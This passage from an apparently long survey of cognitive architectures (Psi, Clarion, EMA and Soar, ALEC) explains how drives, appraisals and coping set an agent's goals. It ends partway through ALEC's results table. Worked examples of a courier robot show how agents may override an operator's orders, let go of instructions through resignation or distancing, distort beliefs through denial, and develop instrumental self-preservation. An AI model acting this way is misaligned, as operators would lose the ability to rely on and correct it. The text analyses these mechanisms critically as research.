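This lets the agent refuse a harmful request if legitimacy outweighs the benefits of complying, but an operator cannot issue an order that the agent must follow regardless of its other needs. A firm prohibition would have to work through legitimacy, and Mikeda and Goertzel list the representation of values and legitimacy among the parts of the design still to be formalised.

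## Clarion: drives generate goals and a supervisor selects among them

Clarion, a cognitive architecture that Ron Sun developed at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, derives an agent's goals from built-in motives, as Psi does. Unlike Psi, it has a separate supervisor that chooses the goal and decides how much the agent relies on explicit reasoning. Sun built Clarion mainly to explain human psychology, so researchers have tested it mostly by simulating experiments on people. In one of these experiments, researchers gave participants a target to reach, so simulating it partly tests how Clarion handles instructions.

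### Two levels and a supervisor

Sun distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can state, from implicit knowledge, which they can use but not directly inspect. Someone can recite the rules of the road, for example, but can't easily explain how they keep a bicycle upright. Clarion stores explicit knowledge as symbolic rules and implicit knowledge in neural networks. Each of its four subsystems has both levels:

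- The *action-centred subsystem* chooses what to do. Its networks learn by trial and error how good each action is likely to be, and its rules specify an action for a given situation and goal.
- The *non-action-centred subsystem* holds general knowledge and reasons with it.
- The *motivational subsystem* has drives at the implicit level and goals at the explicit level.
- The *metacognitive subsystem* is the supervisor. It sets the current goal, produces the reward signals that the agent learns from, filters information and adjusts settings such as learning rates.

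When the agent has to act, both levels of the action-centred subsystem propose an action. Clarion picks one of the two proposals at random, with odds that the supervisor sets.

In *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture*, Sun argues that an architecture needs both drives and goals. The tutorial slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun, *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, explain that several drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues only one goal at a time. They describe drives as diffuse and mostly built in, and goals as specific and able to be taken up or dropped by the agent. A goal also loses activation over time unless the agent sets it again.

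### The drives

Clarion has 17 primary drives. The low-level ones are mostly physiological and the high-level ones mostly social. Sun also divides them into approach and avoidance drives:

| | Approach | Avoidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level | Food, water, reproduction | Sleep, avoiding danger, avoiding unpleasant stimuli | |
| High-level | Nurturance, curiosity, dominance and power, recognition and achievement | Honor, conservation | Affiliation and belongingness, similance, deference, autonomy, fairness |

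In Clarion, similance is the drive to identify with and imitate other people, conservation is the drive to preserve things and keep them in order, and honor is the drive to follow social norms and avoid blame. Wilson, Sun and Lynch (2012), in *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, classify sleep as an avoidance drive because it brings no positive reward of its own.

Like MicroPsi, Clarion has no single drive for self-preservation, only separate drives for food, water, sleep and avoiding danger. Its social drives include deference, the drive to willingly follow a person of higher status, and autonomy, the drive to resist control by others. An order could therefore activate both a drive to obey and a drive to refuse.

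The strength of a drive *d* is roughly

strength_d = gain_d × stimulus_d × deficit_d + baseline_d

The stimulus is how relevant the current situation is to the drive. The deficit is how strongly the agent is inclined towards the drive. For food, this could be how empty the agent's stomach is. For a social drive, it is often a lasting trait, such as a tendency to become anxious around others, so not every Clarion drive builds up the way hunger does. The gain combines three multipliers: one for all drives, one for the approach or avoidance system, and one for the individual drive. The baseline is the drive's strength when nothing activates it.

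Because the equation multiplies stimulus by deficit, an agent with a moderate need may act on it when an opportunity appears. For hunger this creates a problem, since an agent with no food in sight would have no drive to look for any. The slides avoid this with a special formula:

food = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

A starving agent therefore always has some drive to eat. In the slides, the achievement drive has a gain of 0.40 and a baseline of 0.10, so with inputs between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed 0.50. The drive to avoid danger has a gain of 0.98, so it can reach almost twice that.

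### From drives to a goal

The supervisor scores each possible goal *g* by adding up the drives that support it:

score_g = Σ_d relevance_(d→g) × strength_d

The relevance of a drive to a goal is how well the goal would satisfy that drive in the current situation. The supervisor then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of *g* = e^(score_g/τ) / Σ_h e^(score_h/τ)

Here *h* runs over all candidate goals. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the agent almost always chooses the highest-scoring goal, and raising the temperature gives lower-scoring goals a better chance.

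In this example, the courier robot has a low battery and a parcel to deliver. Its two active drives are food, which for the robot means charge, and achievement. The gains come from the slides, and the other numbers are invented. The battery deficit is 0.8, and the food stimulus is 0.5 because the charger is some way off. The achievement deficit is 0.9, and the parcel gives achievement a stimulus of 1.

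food = 0.95 × max(0.24, 0.40) = 0.38

achievement = 0.40 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.10 = 0.46

Recharging serves the food drive fully (relevance 1) and the achievement drive slightly (0.2), since a charged robot can make more deliveries. Delivering the parcel serves achievement (0.9) but not food (0).

recharge = 1 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.472

deliver = 0 × 0.38 + 0.9 × 0.46 = 0.414

With a temperature of 0.1, the courier chooses to recharge about 64% of the time and to deliver about 36%. Clarion also has a winner-take-all option, in which the strongest drive alone determines the goal. The courier's achievement drive is stronger than its food drive, so under that rule it would deliver the parcel. The arbitration rule can therefore affect whether the robot finishes its job, even if its drives stay the same.

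The preferred method in the slides is to add up the drives and give the current goal a bonus, which works much like Psi's selection threshold. If the courier is already delivering and the bonus is 0.1, delivery scores 0.514 and the courier keeps delivering about 60% of the time. If it then passes a charger, the food stimulus rises to 1, although the battery is no emptier than before. The food drive doubles to 0.76, the score for recharging rises to 0.852, and the courier goes to recharge about 97% of the time.

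In practice a designer often sets the relevance values by hand. *Intermediate MS & MCS Setup* (Wilson, 2012), a guide to the Clarion software, shows how to do this. It also adds another sum to the scoring equation, so that inputs other than drives can contribute to a goal's score, each with its own relevance. A designer could use this to let an operator's order raise the score for delivery without activating a drive. The order would be only one term in the score, so a strong enough drive could still outweigh it.

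### How strong drives weaken explicit reasoning

Drives also affect how the agent pursues its goal. The supervisor can use their strength to set the odds of acting on explicit rules, so these odds work like one of MicroPsi's modulators. In several Clarion models these odds follow an inverted U. A little anxiety makes the agent slightly more deliberate, and a lot of anxiety makes it fall back on implicit reactions. In Clarion, anxiety corresponds to strong avoidance drives. One version of the curve is

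probability of explicit control = −0.38*x*² + 0.20*x* + 0.58

where *x* is the strength of the relevant drive. The probability starts at 0.58, peaks at about 0.61 when the drive is at 0.26, and falls to 0.40 when the drive is at its maximum.

This is a second way a drive can lead an agent to violate an instruction. If a designer stores "do not cross the park" as an explicit rule, the rule affects only the actions that the explicit level proposes. A courier with a strong drive to avoid danger might keep delivery as its goal and still cut across the park, because the supervisor has shifted control to habits that don't include the rule.

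### Performance under pressure

*A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias* (Wilson, Sun and Mathews, 2010) uses this curve to simulate a 2003 experiment by Lambert and colleagues. In it, 127 people saw a Black or white face for a fifth of a second, then a picture of a gun or a tool for a tenth of a second. They had just over half a second to classify the object. Half expected their answers to stay private, and the others expected to discuss them with the group. Those who expected a discussion made more errors that fitted a racial stereotype, such as taking a tool for a gun after seeing a Black face.

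In the simulation, a neural network linked faces to objects, while explicit rules classified the object by its actual features. The only active drive was honor. Its strength depended on each agent's predisposition to anxiety, *a*, which ranged from 0 to 5. The strength was tanh(0.12*a*) in the private group and tanh(0.36*a*) in the public group. For example, an agent with *a* = 2.5 has a drive strength of 0.29 in private and 0.72 in public. Under the inverted U, it uses explicit rules about 61% of the time in private and 53% in public.

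The 128 simulated agents made errors on 20% of trials in the private group and 24% in the public group. Across both groups, they mistook tools for guns in 24.7% of trials after a Black face and 21.9% after a white face, compared with 24% and 22% for people. Explicit control averaged 0.60 in the private group and 0.53 in the public group, the same as Lambert's estimates for people.

Much of this match comes from how Wilson and colleagues set up the model. They trained the network to pair Black faces with guns about 56% of the time because that was Lambert's estimate of people's bias when control failed. They also used Lambert's analysis to choose the two curves for the honor drive. A more informative result is that, as in people, an agent's bias predicted its errors especially well only when the agent was both anxious and in the public group. In the model, this follows from how drives, the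 supervisor and implicit reactions work together.

Psychologists disagree about why pressure harms performance. One theory is that anxiety distracts people from the task. Another is that it makes them attend too closely to skills that work better automatically. *A Mechanistic Account of Stress-Induced Performance Degradation* (Wilson and Sun, 2020) combines parts of the existing theories in a Clarion account. The inverted U makes this possible because the same drive can increase or reduce explicit control, depending on its strength. It also makes the account hard to refute, because a modeller can attribute a fall in performance to either too much deliberation or too little, unless something other than the performance data fixes the agent's position on the curve.

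### Self-control as a choice about reasoning

A more recent model replaces the curve with a calculation of costs and benefits. Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, treat self-control as a decision by the supervisor about how explicit the agent's processing should be. The utility of a given level of explicitness is

utility = explicitness × (*α* × value of the goal − *c*)

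The value of a goal is the sum of the active drives, each multiplied by how well the goal would satisfy it. The constant *α* scales the benefit of explicit reasoning, and *c* scales its cost. If the benefit exceeds the cost, the agent tends to reason explicitly. As the drives behind the goal weaken, the agent relies more on its implicit reactions.

Gomez and Sun applied this to an experiment by Schmeichel on whether using self-control leaves people with less of it. Some of the 141 participants had to ignore distracting words while watching a video, and then each participant took one of two memory tests. In the simulation, the achievement drive started at a strength of 0.7 and weakened faster in agents that had to ignore the words. The goal satisfied the drive to a degree of 0.9. With *α* at 1 and *c* at 0.16, explicit reasoning stops being worthwhile once the drive falls below about 0.18.

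| | Ignored the words | Watched freely |
|---|---|---|
| People, first test | 32.88 | 34.68 |
| Agents, first test | 31.8 | 35.1 |
| People, second test | 34.87 | 38.32 |
| Agents, second test | 33.5 | 38.0 |

Gomez and Sun report that none of these differences was statistically significant for people or agents. The model therefore reproduces a difference that might be due to chance, and does so only if the drive is made to weaken faster in one group.

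Their other simulation has a clearer conflict between a rule and an impulse. In an experiment by Friese and colleagues, 85 people rated fruit and chocolate and took a reaction-time test of their implicit preferences. They then chose five items to take while remembering either one digit or eight. Stated preferences better predicted how many chocolates people chose when they had one digit to remember (a correlation of 0.60, against 0.12 for implicit preferences), while implicit preferences were the better predictor when they had eight (0.45 against 0.24).

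The simulated participants had explicit rules that followed the instructions and favoured healthy food, and a neural network that preferred chocolate. Their correlations were 0.60 and 0.11 with one digit, and 0.45 and 0.23 with eight. Even two groups of people of this size would rarely agree so closely, so the agreement probably comes partly from how the simulated participants were set up. Gomez and Sun say they did not attempt a quantitative fit. They also set the level of explicitness directly, at 0.7 to 1.0 for one digit and 0.4 to 0.6 for eight, so drives did not cause the shift. The simulation still shows how an agent that keeps its instructions in explicit rules could follow them less when it is busy, even when they have not changed.

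### An assigned goal in an air traffic control game

*The Effects of Performance Motivation*, by Brooks, Wilson and Sun, uses Clarion to simulate an experiment by the psychologists Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman. This simulation is the closest Clarion comes to an explicit instruction. Participants landed simulated aircraft, which arrived every seven seconds on average and had four to six minutes of fuel. They had to move each plane down through three holding levels and then choose a runway that suited its type and the weather. They earned 50 points for each landing, and lost 10 for breaking a rule and 100 for a crash.

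Kanfer and Ackerman told some participants to do their best and others to score 2,200 points, a target they expected only about 10% to reach. Among people who had practised the keystrokes but not studied the rules, those with the target landed fewer planes, whether their ability was high or low.

Brooks and colleagues represent the assigned goal as a stimulus to a drive. The goal would activate an approach drive, such as achievement, in someone confident of reaching it, but would activate an avoidance drive and cause anxiety in someone who doubts they can. They argue that a moderately anxious person thinks more explicitly about the task, which interferes with learning it by trial and error.

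The simulation leaves out most of this chain. Brooks and colleagues assumed that the effects of the drives were constant for each participant and set by hand how often agents used the explicit level, at 20% of the time for agents with the target and 5% for agents without it. Neither the agents' inputs nor their rewards included the target of 2,200, so agents could not compare their scores with it or plan how to reach it. The experiment therefore does not test whether Clarion agents follow instructions.

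Twenty agents in each condition played ten rounds each, and Brooks and colleagues treated the first four rounds as training. As in the human experiment, agents with the target landed fewer planes, whether their ability was high or low. The agents' initial explicit rules specified which moves were available, such as landing a plane from the lowest level, but not which were best, so relying on these rules four times as often was likely to slow the agents' progress. Brooks and colleagues could compare only the general pattern with the human results because the original data were no longer available. People learned faster than the agents in the early rounds, and the agents had to replay each event about five times between rounds to reach human-like scores.

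Kanfer and Ackerman found no such harm when participants had studied the rules beforehand, but Brooks and colleagues did not simulate that condition. Simulating it would have been a useful test, because the same increase in explicit thinking should do less harm, or even help, once an agent has good rules.

In Clarion's theory, an instruction can also create a new drive derived from the primary ones. For example, an order from a superior might produce a drive to finish the delivery whose strength comes from deference. That drive would then compete with hunger, autonomy and the other drives in the scoring equation. None of these routes makes an order binding. The supervisor can filter the agent's outputs, which might let a designer block a forbidden action regardless of the drives, but the simulations did not use it for that.

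### What a good fit to human data shows

All of these simulations reproduce published psychology results, which the modellers knew when they decided which drive was active, how strong it was and how it affected explicit control. A good fit shows that Clarion can produce the human pattern. It would be stronger evidence that people work this way if the researchers had chosen the settings using one experiment and used them to predict another.

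Even a perfect fit to the human data would be weak evidence that Clarion's design suits an artificial agent, because the experiments are mostly about human failings. People misjudge objects because of stereotypes when others are watching, grab chocolate when they are distracted and do worse when given a hard target. A model of psychology should reproduce these failings, but they would be undesirable in a delivery robot. A better test would be to give the same task to agents with and without drives and compare their performance, as Dörner and Starker did for Psi's modulators.

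Sun's group came somewhat closer to this in a simulation of 120 agents looking for food on a grid. A rule required agents that picked up food worth 50 units of energy to put 20 units into a common store, which helped agents that were running out. The agents had drives for food, reproduction and honor, and the researchers varied the gain on each. Agents generally lived longer when the food drive was strong relative to the others. Where food was plentiful, a weaker honor drive also helped them survive, which suggests that a drive to follow rules can shorten an agent's life even when obeying is easiest. Where food was scarce, the settings made little difference. The strength of the drives affected how well the agents did, but the study did not compare these agents with ones that simply planned how to stay alive.

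### Sun's argument about trust

Performance is only one of Sun's reasons for giving artificial agents drives. He also argues that designers cannot specify in advance what an agent should want in every situation, especially in a complex and unpredictable environment, but they can give it a stable set of internal needs. People who understood those needs would have some idea of how the agent would behave even in circumstances nobody foresaw.

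Sun then compares this with trust between people. To trust someone, we need to know what motivates them, which is easier when their motives resemble our own. He thinks that humans evolved this tendency while struggling to survive in groups, and that machines could benefit from it if they had similar motives, including hunger, achievement, affiliation and respect for social norms. He regards the trust people place in a self-driving car or a robot vacuum cleaner as limited.

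Clarion's software can report the strength of every drive alongside the goal the agent has chosen, so a developer can check which motives were active when the agent switched goals. This would be harder to check in an agent whose priorities are spread across a large neural network.

But an operator may understand what an agent wants and still be unable to rely on it. A person who understands a rival's ambition may trust them less as a result. Sun's list of drives includes one for dominance and power and another for resisting control, and an operator might reasonably prefer a machine without either. Humans share all of the drives on the list and still deceive one another. Stable needs also do not guarantee stable behaviour, since Clarion chooses goals partly at random. It can also lose explicit control when its avoidance drives are strong, which may be when an operator most needs it to follow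 instructions. A designer could leave out the troublesome drives and reduce the randomness, but the agent's motives would then be less like a person's, and Sun's argument depends on that resemblance. The simulations of pressure, self-control and air traffic control did not test whether people could predict what a Clarion agent would do or were willing to rely on it.

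## EMA and Soar: emotions computed from the agent's own plans

An EMA agent starts with goals and plans, and its emotions come from checking how events affect them. In Psi and Clarion, by contrast, needs or drives come first and reasoning works out how to satisfy them. An EMA agent has no hunger or curiosity that builds up over time.

Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella developed EMA at the University of Southern California, with funding from the US Army, and described it in *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (2004). It controls virtual humans, simulated characters that trainees can talk to. The name stands for "Emotion and Adaptation", the title of a 1991 book by the psychologist Richard Lazarus. Lazarus described emotion as a cycle of appraisal and *coping*, the person's response to the appraisal. Problem-focused coping changes the situation, while emotion-focused coping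 changes how the person sees it. For example, a driver who feels guilty about causing an accident might make amends or decide that the other driver was to blame. Gratch and Marsella believed theirs was the first computer model to cover both kinds of coping.

### From a plan to an emotion

EMA first builds a *causal interpretation*, a record of what the agent believes has happened, what is true now and what might happen next. The record links each action to the conditions it needs and the effects it should have. The courier robot's record might contain a plan to cross a bridge, the belief that crossing leads to the address, and the possibility that a storm will close the bridge first. States that matter to the agent have a utility between −100 and 100, and possible events have probabilities. The record also includes the agent's intentions, which can differ from its preferences.

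EMA then appraises each event that helps or hinders a state the agent cares about. Four variables do most of the work:

- **Desirability** is the utility at stake. It is negative if the event blocks something the agent wants or brings about something it doesn't want.
- **Likelihood** is the probability of the event.
- **Causal attribution** assigns blame or credit, in the original version simply to whoever carried out the action.
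- **Controllability** is the chance that the agent could reverse a bad outcome or preserve a good one.

Appraisal itself involves no further reasoning. Marsella and Gratch (2009) describe it in *EMA* as a fast, automatic check of everything in the agent's working memory, which lets it act as an interrupt in Simon's sense. Emotions can still develop slowly because reasoning is slow. The courier may need time to work out that a storm threatens the delivery, but appraisal follows as soon as that threat enters the causal interpretation.

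The pattern of appraisals determines which emotion label applies:

| Label | Appraisal in the 2009 version |
|---|---|
| Surprise | The agent could not have predicted the event |
| Hope | Desirable but not certain |
| Joy | Desirable and certain |
| Fear | Undesirable but not certain |
| Sadness | Undesirable and certain |
| Anger | Undesirable, someone else is to blame, and the agent has some control |
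| Guilt | Undesirable for someone else, and the agent caused it |

The basic formula for intensity is

intensity = |desirability × likelihood|

A 10% chance of losing something worth 50 produces a fear of 5. Labels such as "fear" are mainly a convenience for tasks like choosing a facial expression. The agent's response depends on the appraisal values behind them.

An agent in EMA usually has several emotions at once. EMA adds up the intensities of each type to produce a mood, which changes more slowly. The mood strengthens matching emotions, so an agent with equal hope and fear about an event will attend to the fear if its mood is already fearful. The agent then copes with the strongest emotion connected with what it is currently thinking about.

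### Fear that leads to action or resignation

Suppose an operator has told the courier to deliver a parcel, and the delivery has a utility of 60. The route over the bridge has a 70% chance of working if nothing interferes, but there is an 80% chance that a storm will close the bridge. These numbers are invented. EMA appraises the plan and the threat separately:

hope = 60 × 0.7 = 42

fear = |−60 × 0.8| = 48

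Fear is stronger, so the agent copes with the threat unless its mood favours hope. What it does depends on how much control it has. Gratch and Marsella, in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, measure this by the chance of repairing the plan if the threat comes true. They estimate the overall chance of reaching the goal as

P(goal) = P(plan works) × (1 − P(threat)) + P(repair) × P(threat)

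If the courier knows a good detour, the chance of repair might be 0.75. The delivery then has a 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 74% chance of success. Control is high, so the courier forms an intention to take the detour and the planner works out the new route. The storm no longer threatens the plan, so EMA removes the fear.

Without a detour, the chance of repair might be only 0.1, which reduces the chance of success to 22%. The fear is still 48, but the courier has little control. It can wait if the storm seems likely to pass. Otherwise, EMA favours responses such as these:

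- *Resignation* drops the intention to deliver the parcel. The courier still values the delivery but stops planning for it, so the threat comes to its attention less often.
- *Distancing* lowers the value of the delivery. If the utility falls from 60 to 40, fear falls from 48 to 32.
- *Wishful thinking* lowers the estimated chance of a storm. If this falls from 80% to 50%, fear falls to 30.

EMA can also produce fear about the agent's own survival without a survival drive. A state that the agent values only as a means to something else gets its utility from the goals it supports. For a subgoal *s*, the formula is

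utility(*s*) = Σ_g utility(*g*) × P(*g*) × (1 − P(repair *s*)) / P(*s*)

where *g* runs over those goals. Suppose the courier has a 72% chance of making the delivery and a 90% chance that its battery will last. If the battery runs flat, it has a 20% chance of finding power some other way. Keeping the battery charged is then worth 60 × 0.72 × 0.8 / 0.9 = 38.4, and a threat to the charge produces considerable fear. If the courier could almost certainly find power elsewhere (95%), the charge would be worth only 2.4. The result is instrumental self-preservation with an emotion attached.

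### How coping can undo an instruction

In Psi and Clarion, an instruction fails when a stronger need or drive outcompetes it, but in EMA it can fail even when nothing competes with it. The courier with no detour has only one goal, yet it can give up the delivery through resignation or come to value it less through distancing. Ranking the operator's orders above all other goals would not prevent this, because no other goal is competing with the order.

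Giving up is often sensible, and an ordinary planner would also abandon a delivery that was almost certain to fail. But the planner would still value the delivery as much as before, so it would have a reason to try again when the storm passed. A courier that had distanced itself from the delivery might not try again, because it would value the delivery less.

Gratch and Marsella illustrate coping with Dr. Tom, a simulated cancer specialist whose 11-year-old patient, Jimmy, is dying in severe pain. A human participant plays Jimmy's mother and asks Dr. Tom to end her son's suffering. Dr. Tom agrees and forms an intention to do so, but the planner finds only one way, which is to give large doses of morphine. Dr. Tom believes this may hasten Jimmy's death, an outcome with a utility of −100 for Dr. Tom. He now intends to get the mother's approval for the morphine but hopes she will refuse, and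 he may try to talk her out of it.

When the mother approves the treatment, the chance of hastening death rises to 90%, and the intensity of the negative appraisal to 90. EMA also produces anger at her, since her approval made the outcome possible. Dr. Tom copes by denial, lowering the estimated probability that morphine will hasten Jimmy's death. Fear and anger fall, and the agent can go ahead with the request. Here coping preserves the instruction by distorting a belief about its consequences, which could be more dangerous than openly refusing.

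Prohibitions are vulnerable too, because EMA represents social rules as utilities. If an operator tells the courier not to damage a flower bed, the damage gets a negative utility. A courier under pressure to deliver on time could make that utility less negative, or lower its estimate of the chance that a shortcut will damage the flowers. EMA agents can also suppress information by no longer monitoring a source of distress, so the courier might fail to notice the damage it was causing.

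Gratch and Marsella recognised that an agent "shouldn't be free to simply wish away important goals or beliefs". EMA therefore changes beliefs and utilities in small steps and reverses a change if new observations contradict it. This works better for beliefs than for goals, because a closed bridge can show the courier that it was wrong about the storm, but no observation can show it how much the delivery should matter. The designer can also limit how far coping can adjust a utility. Setting that limit to zero for an operator's instructions would prevent distancing, although the agent could still resign itself to failure.

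Gratch and Marsella argue that apparently irrational beliefs may be useful overall, because emotion-focused coping can reduce people's stress and strengthen their relationships. The case for letting a courier robot deceive itself is much weaker, because it has no stress-related illness to avoid.

### Feelings as rewards in Soar

EMA runs on Soar, a cognitive architecture that repeatedly proposes operations, selects one and carries it out. EMA reasons one operation at a time, while its appraisal rules run automatically alongside. As Dancy (2019) notes in *A hybrid cognitive architecture with primal affect and physiology*, Robert Marinier and colleagues also built appraisal into a version of Soar.

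Marinier, John Laird and Richard Lewis tied appraisals to the steps an agent goes through whenever it acts. They used a sequence proposed by Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators: perceive, encode, attend, comprehend, task, intend, decode and motor action. For example, the agent learns how sudden an event is when it perceives the event, and whether the event helps the current goal when it comprehends it. When the agent intends an action, it also predicts the result, so it can later judge how far the actual result differs. The agent needs much of this information anyway, so appraisal adds little work.

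In this model, the intensity of an emotion depends partly on surprise. Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, summarise the rule as

intensity ∝ [(1 − *P*)(1 − *D*) + *P* × *D*] × *U*

*P* is how probable the outcome seemed beforehand, *D* is how far that probability has changed, and *U* is the utility. If the courier was 80% sure that the bridge would be open and finds it closed, *D* is 0.8 and the part in brackets is 0.68. If the bridge is open, *D* is 0.2 and the part in brackets is 0.32. The bad news has a stronger effect here because the courier expected it less.

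The agent combines its current emotion with a slower-changing mood to produce a *feeling*, a positive or negative value that serves as its reward for learning. In a simulated navigation task, Marinier and Laird compared agents that learned from their feelings with one that received a reward only on reaching the goal. The agents with feelings learned faster because they received feedback before reaching the goal.

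That result is some evidence that appraisal can improve behaviour, but an engineer could also speed up learning without a model of emotion, by rewarding each step towards the goal. The advantage of appraisal is that the same general variables could provide feedback on many tasks, so the designer would not need a new progress measure for each one.

Using feelings as a reward would be risky for an agent that could also cope as EMA does, because denial and distancing weaken a negative feeling without improving the situation. Such an agent could learn to deceive itself or to stop caring about difficult instructions.

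### Comparing EMA with people

EMA's main early application was the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, a virtual-reality system for training army officers. In its scenario, a military vehicle has hit a civilian car and seriously injured a boy, and the trainee must deal with a sergeant, a medic and the boy's mother. EMA influences both what these characters say and their expressions. If the trainee arrives and asks what happened, the sergeant talks about the accident, which has the strongest emotion attached to it, rather than the trainee's arrival, which is the most recent event. When shifting blame, the sergeant says that the other driver "rammed into us".

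Fifteen cadets had tried the system by 2004, and Gratch and Marsella report that most rated the characters' behaviour as quite natural. Such ratings are weak evidence for the underlying model, because trainees in earlier trials mistook long pauses caused by slow speech-processing software for emotional turmoil and wondered what the characters were hiding.

A stricter test used a clinical questionnaire that describes stressful situations, such as an argument with a boss, and asks people how they would feel and cope as each one develops. The researchers gave EMA the same situations and compared its responses with those typical of healthy adults. *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans* reports that the model "did quite well" but needed further development in places. Partly because of this work, Marsella and Gratch later added control to the rule for anger.

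They also modelled a scene they had filmed by accident, when a pigeon flew through a window during a study of gestures. In 2.6 seconds, an actor turned towards the sound, backed away, raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird, and then smiled and showed concern for it. EMA reproduces most of this sequence. At first the bird is too close to hit, so the agent has little control and retreats in fear. Retreating makes the umbrella usable, which raises control and turns fear into anger. But when the bird gets caught in another actor's hair, EMA predicts anger where the real actor showed concern. Marsella and Gratch had chosen the possible actions and their timing to fit the video, so this failure is more informative than the successes.

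The most controlled comparison used the board game Battleship. Gratch and colleagues recruited 107 people, who could win or lose up to $10. Their opponent secretly worked for the researchers, watched their board through a hidden camera and decided which shots hit. The players rated their emotions and their chance of winning at the start, middle and end. The analysis covered 101 of them, of whom 53 won and 48 lost. On average, players put their chance at 55% at the start, 76% when they were winning and 27% when they were losing.

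This let the researchers test rival formulas for emotional intensity. EMA predicts that hope grows as victory becomes more likely, and that joy appears only once victory is certain. Models based on changes in expectation, such as Marinier's, can predict that hope fades if a player keeps gaining ground but more slowly. The formulas clearly differed in how well they predicted people's emotions. Positive emotions were also stronger than negative ones, which a formula that treats gains and losses alike would not predict.

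The same games provided evidence about coping. Players who were losing came to value winning less, as EMA's distancing strategy predicts. Players who were winning came to value it more, but EMA made no prediction about them. The pattern was reversed in people who had not cared much about winning at the start. The results also suggested that EMA's version of wishful thinking needed to be extended.

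### Does appraisal improve decisions?

The comparisons between EMA and people don't show that an agent makes better decisions with EMA than without it. Appraisal models are more obviously useful for expression, such as making a character look worried at the right moment. Gratch and Marsella accept that even in planning, simple decision theory could serve some of the same purposes. But they argue that one set of appraisals can guide planning, speech and gesture together, which makes the agent easier to design and its behaviour more consistent.

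They also point out that expected utility can hide a conflict. If an action has a very good effect and an equally likely, equally bad one, the two cancel out and the action scores the same as doing nothing. EMA appraises the effects separately, so the agent can notice the conflict and look for a way to avoid the harm. A planner could keep the effects separate without calling them hope and fear, but appraisal does so by default. In *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems*, Gratch and Marsella argue more broadly that appraisal helps an agent recognise threats and opportunities and direct its resources towards them.

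Research on emotional agents still concentrates on recognising and expressing emotion. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 298 studies and classified 32% as mainly about recognising emotions and 30% as mainly about expressing them. Another 25% dealt with how emotions arise in an agent and affect its thinking, which includes appraisal. The review lists the difficulty of computing appraisal variables as a continuing problem. EMA illustrates this difficulty, because Marsella and Gratch had to define eight facts about the scene and seven possible actions by hand to model a 2.6-second encounter with a pigeon.

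Language models can make much of this work unnecessary because they can read an ordinary description of an event and judge whether it helps a goal, who caused it and what the agent could do about it. Zall and colleagues describe agents that appraise their surroundings to infer an internal emotional state, which guides their decisions and replies. They also report that systems built on language models misread context and have limited emotional reasoning, but their review mostly covers work published up to 2025, and newer models may do better.

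A designer could use a language model only to estimate the appraisal variables and leave coping to explicit rules like EMA's. An operator could then see whether the agent had dropped an instruction, valued it less or changed a belief about it. If the language model also chooses the action, its stated appraisal may not have caused the choice. Researchers have found that language models contain representations of emotions that nobody designed, but a model's report of "fear" does not show whether such a representation affected its decision.

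## Robots and learners whose reward comes from drives

The Soar agents in the navigation task learned from feelings about a goal that researchers had set. An agent can also learn from the state of its own body, with a reward for anything that brings a need closer to its target. The designer chooses the needs, and the agent learns by trial and error which behaviour satisfies them.

### ALEC's survival task

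Sandra Gadanho built an agent of this kind, ALEC, to control a small simulated robot (*Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task*, 2003). The robot had to keep its battery charged, avoid collisions and keep moving in a closed maze with a light in each of two opposite corners.

These goals conflict because the lights are also the energy sources, and a light releases energy only when the robot bumps into it. The robot charges through light sensors at its rear, so after the bump it has a short time to turn around. Each light runs out after a few charges and recovers too slowly to be the robot's only source, so the robot has to travel between the two lights.

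The robot chooses among three ready-made behaviours: avoiding obstacles, seeking light and following walls. All three are unreliable, and wall following sometimes leaves the robot stuck against a wall. ALEC has to learn which one to use and when to switch.

### How the two systems choose a behaviour

ALEC's emotion system tracks three bodily variables. Energy is the battery level, welfare drops in a collision, and activity drops when the robot stays still. Their weights are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The system combines them into a well-being value, which serves as the robot's reward:

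well-being = 0.6 × current state + changes of state + 0.2 × predicted changes

The current state scores 1 if every variable is on target or improving, and otherwise scores minus the largest weighted deviation. A variable adds its weight when it returns to its target, subtracts 0.4 times its weight when it leaves its target, and subtracts its full weight when it becomes dangerously low. Predictions come from cues such as a brightening light.

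For example, energy leaves its target state when it falls below 0.6 and returns only when it reaches 0.9. At 0.59 it is 0.31 short of 0.9, which is 34% of the largest possible shortfall. If the other variables are on target and there are no predictions, well-being at that moment is 0.6 × (−0.34) − 0.4 = −0.61. When the robot recharges to 0.9, well-being jumps to 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6.

The emotion system uses these rewards to estimate how much well-being each behaviour will bring in the long run. It stores the estimates in neural networks, which can generalise to new situations but tend to have trouble distinguishing similar situations with opposite outcomes.

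The cognitive system stores exceptions as explicit rules, using a method adapted from Clarion. One possible rule is "if energy is at least 0.6, welfare is at most 0.6 and there are many obstacles nearby, avoid obstacles". ALEC adds a rule when a behaviour succeeds, broadens the rule if it keeps working, and narrows or deletes it if it doesn't. In the better of the first two versions, a behaviour counts as successful if it brings a bodily variable back to its target or out of danger.

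ALEC makes the final choice by adding 1.0 to the emotion system's estimate for any behaviour that a rule recommends, then picking a behaviour at random, with higher scores more likely to be picked. The rules can therefore correct the emotion system, but they can't always override it. Suppose the robot is facing a light and the estimates are 0.6 for avoiding obstacles, 0.2 for seeking light and 0.1 for following walls. With an invented temperature of 0.2, the robot has about an 11% chance of seeking the light. A rule that recommends seeking light raises that behaviour's score to 1.2 and its chance to about 95%. But if bad experiences with collisions have raised the estimate for avoiding obstacles to 1.5, the robot has only about an 18% chance of seeking the light, even with the rule.

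### Both systems together and each alone

Gadanho ran each version of the controller 100 times for three million steps, and measured performance over the last 500,000:

| Version | Average well-being | Average energy | Steps in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems learn | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.74% |
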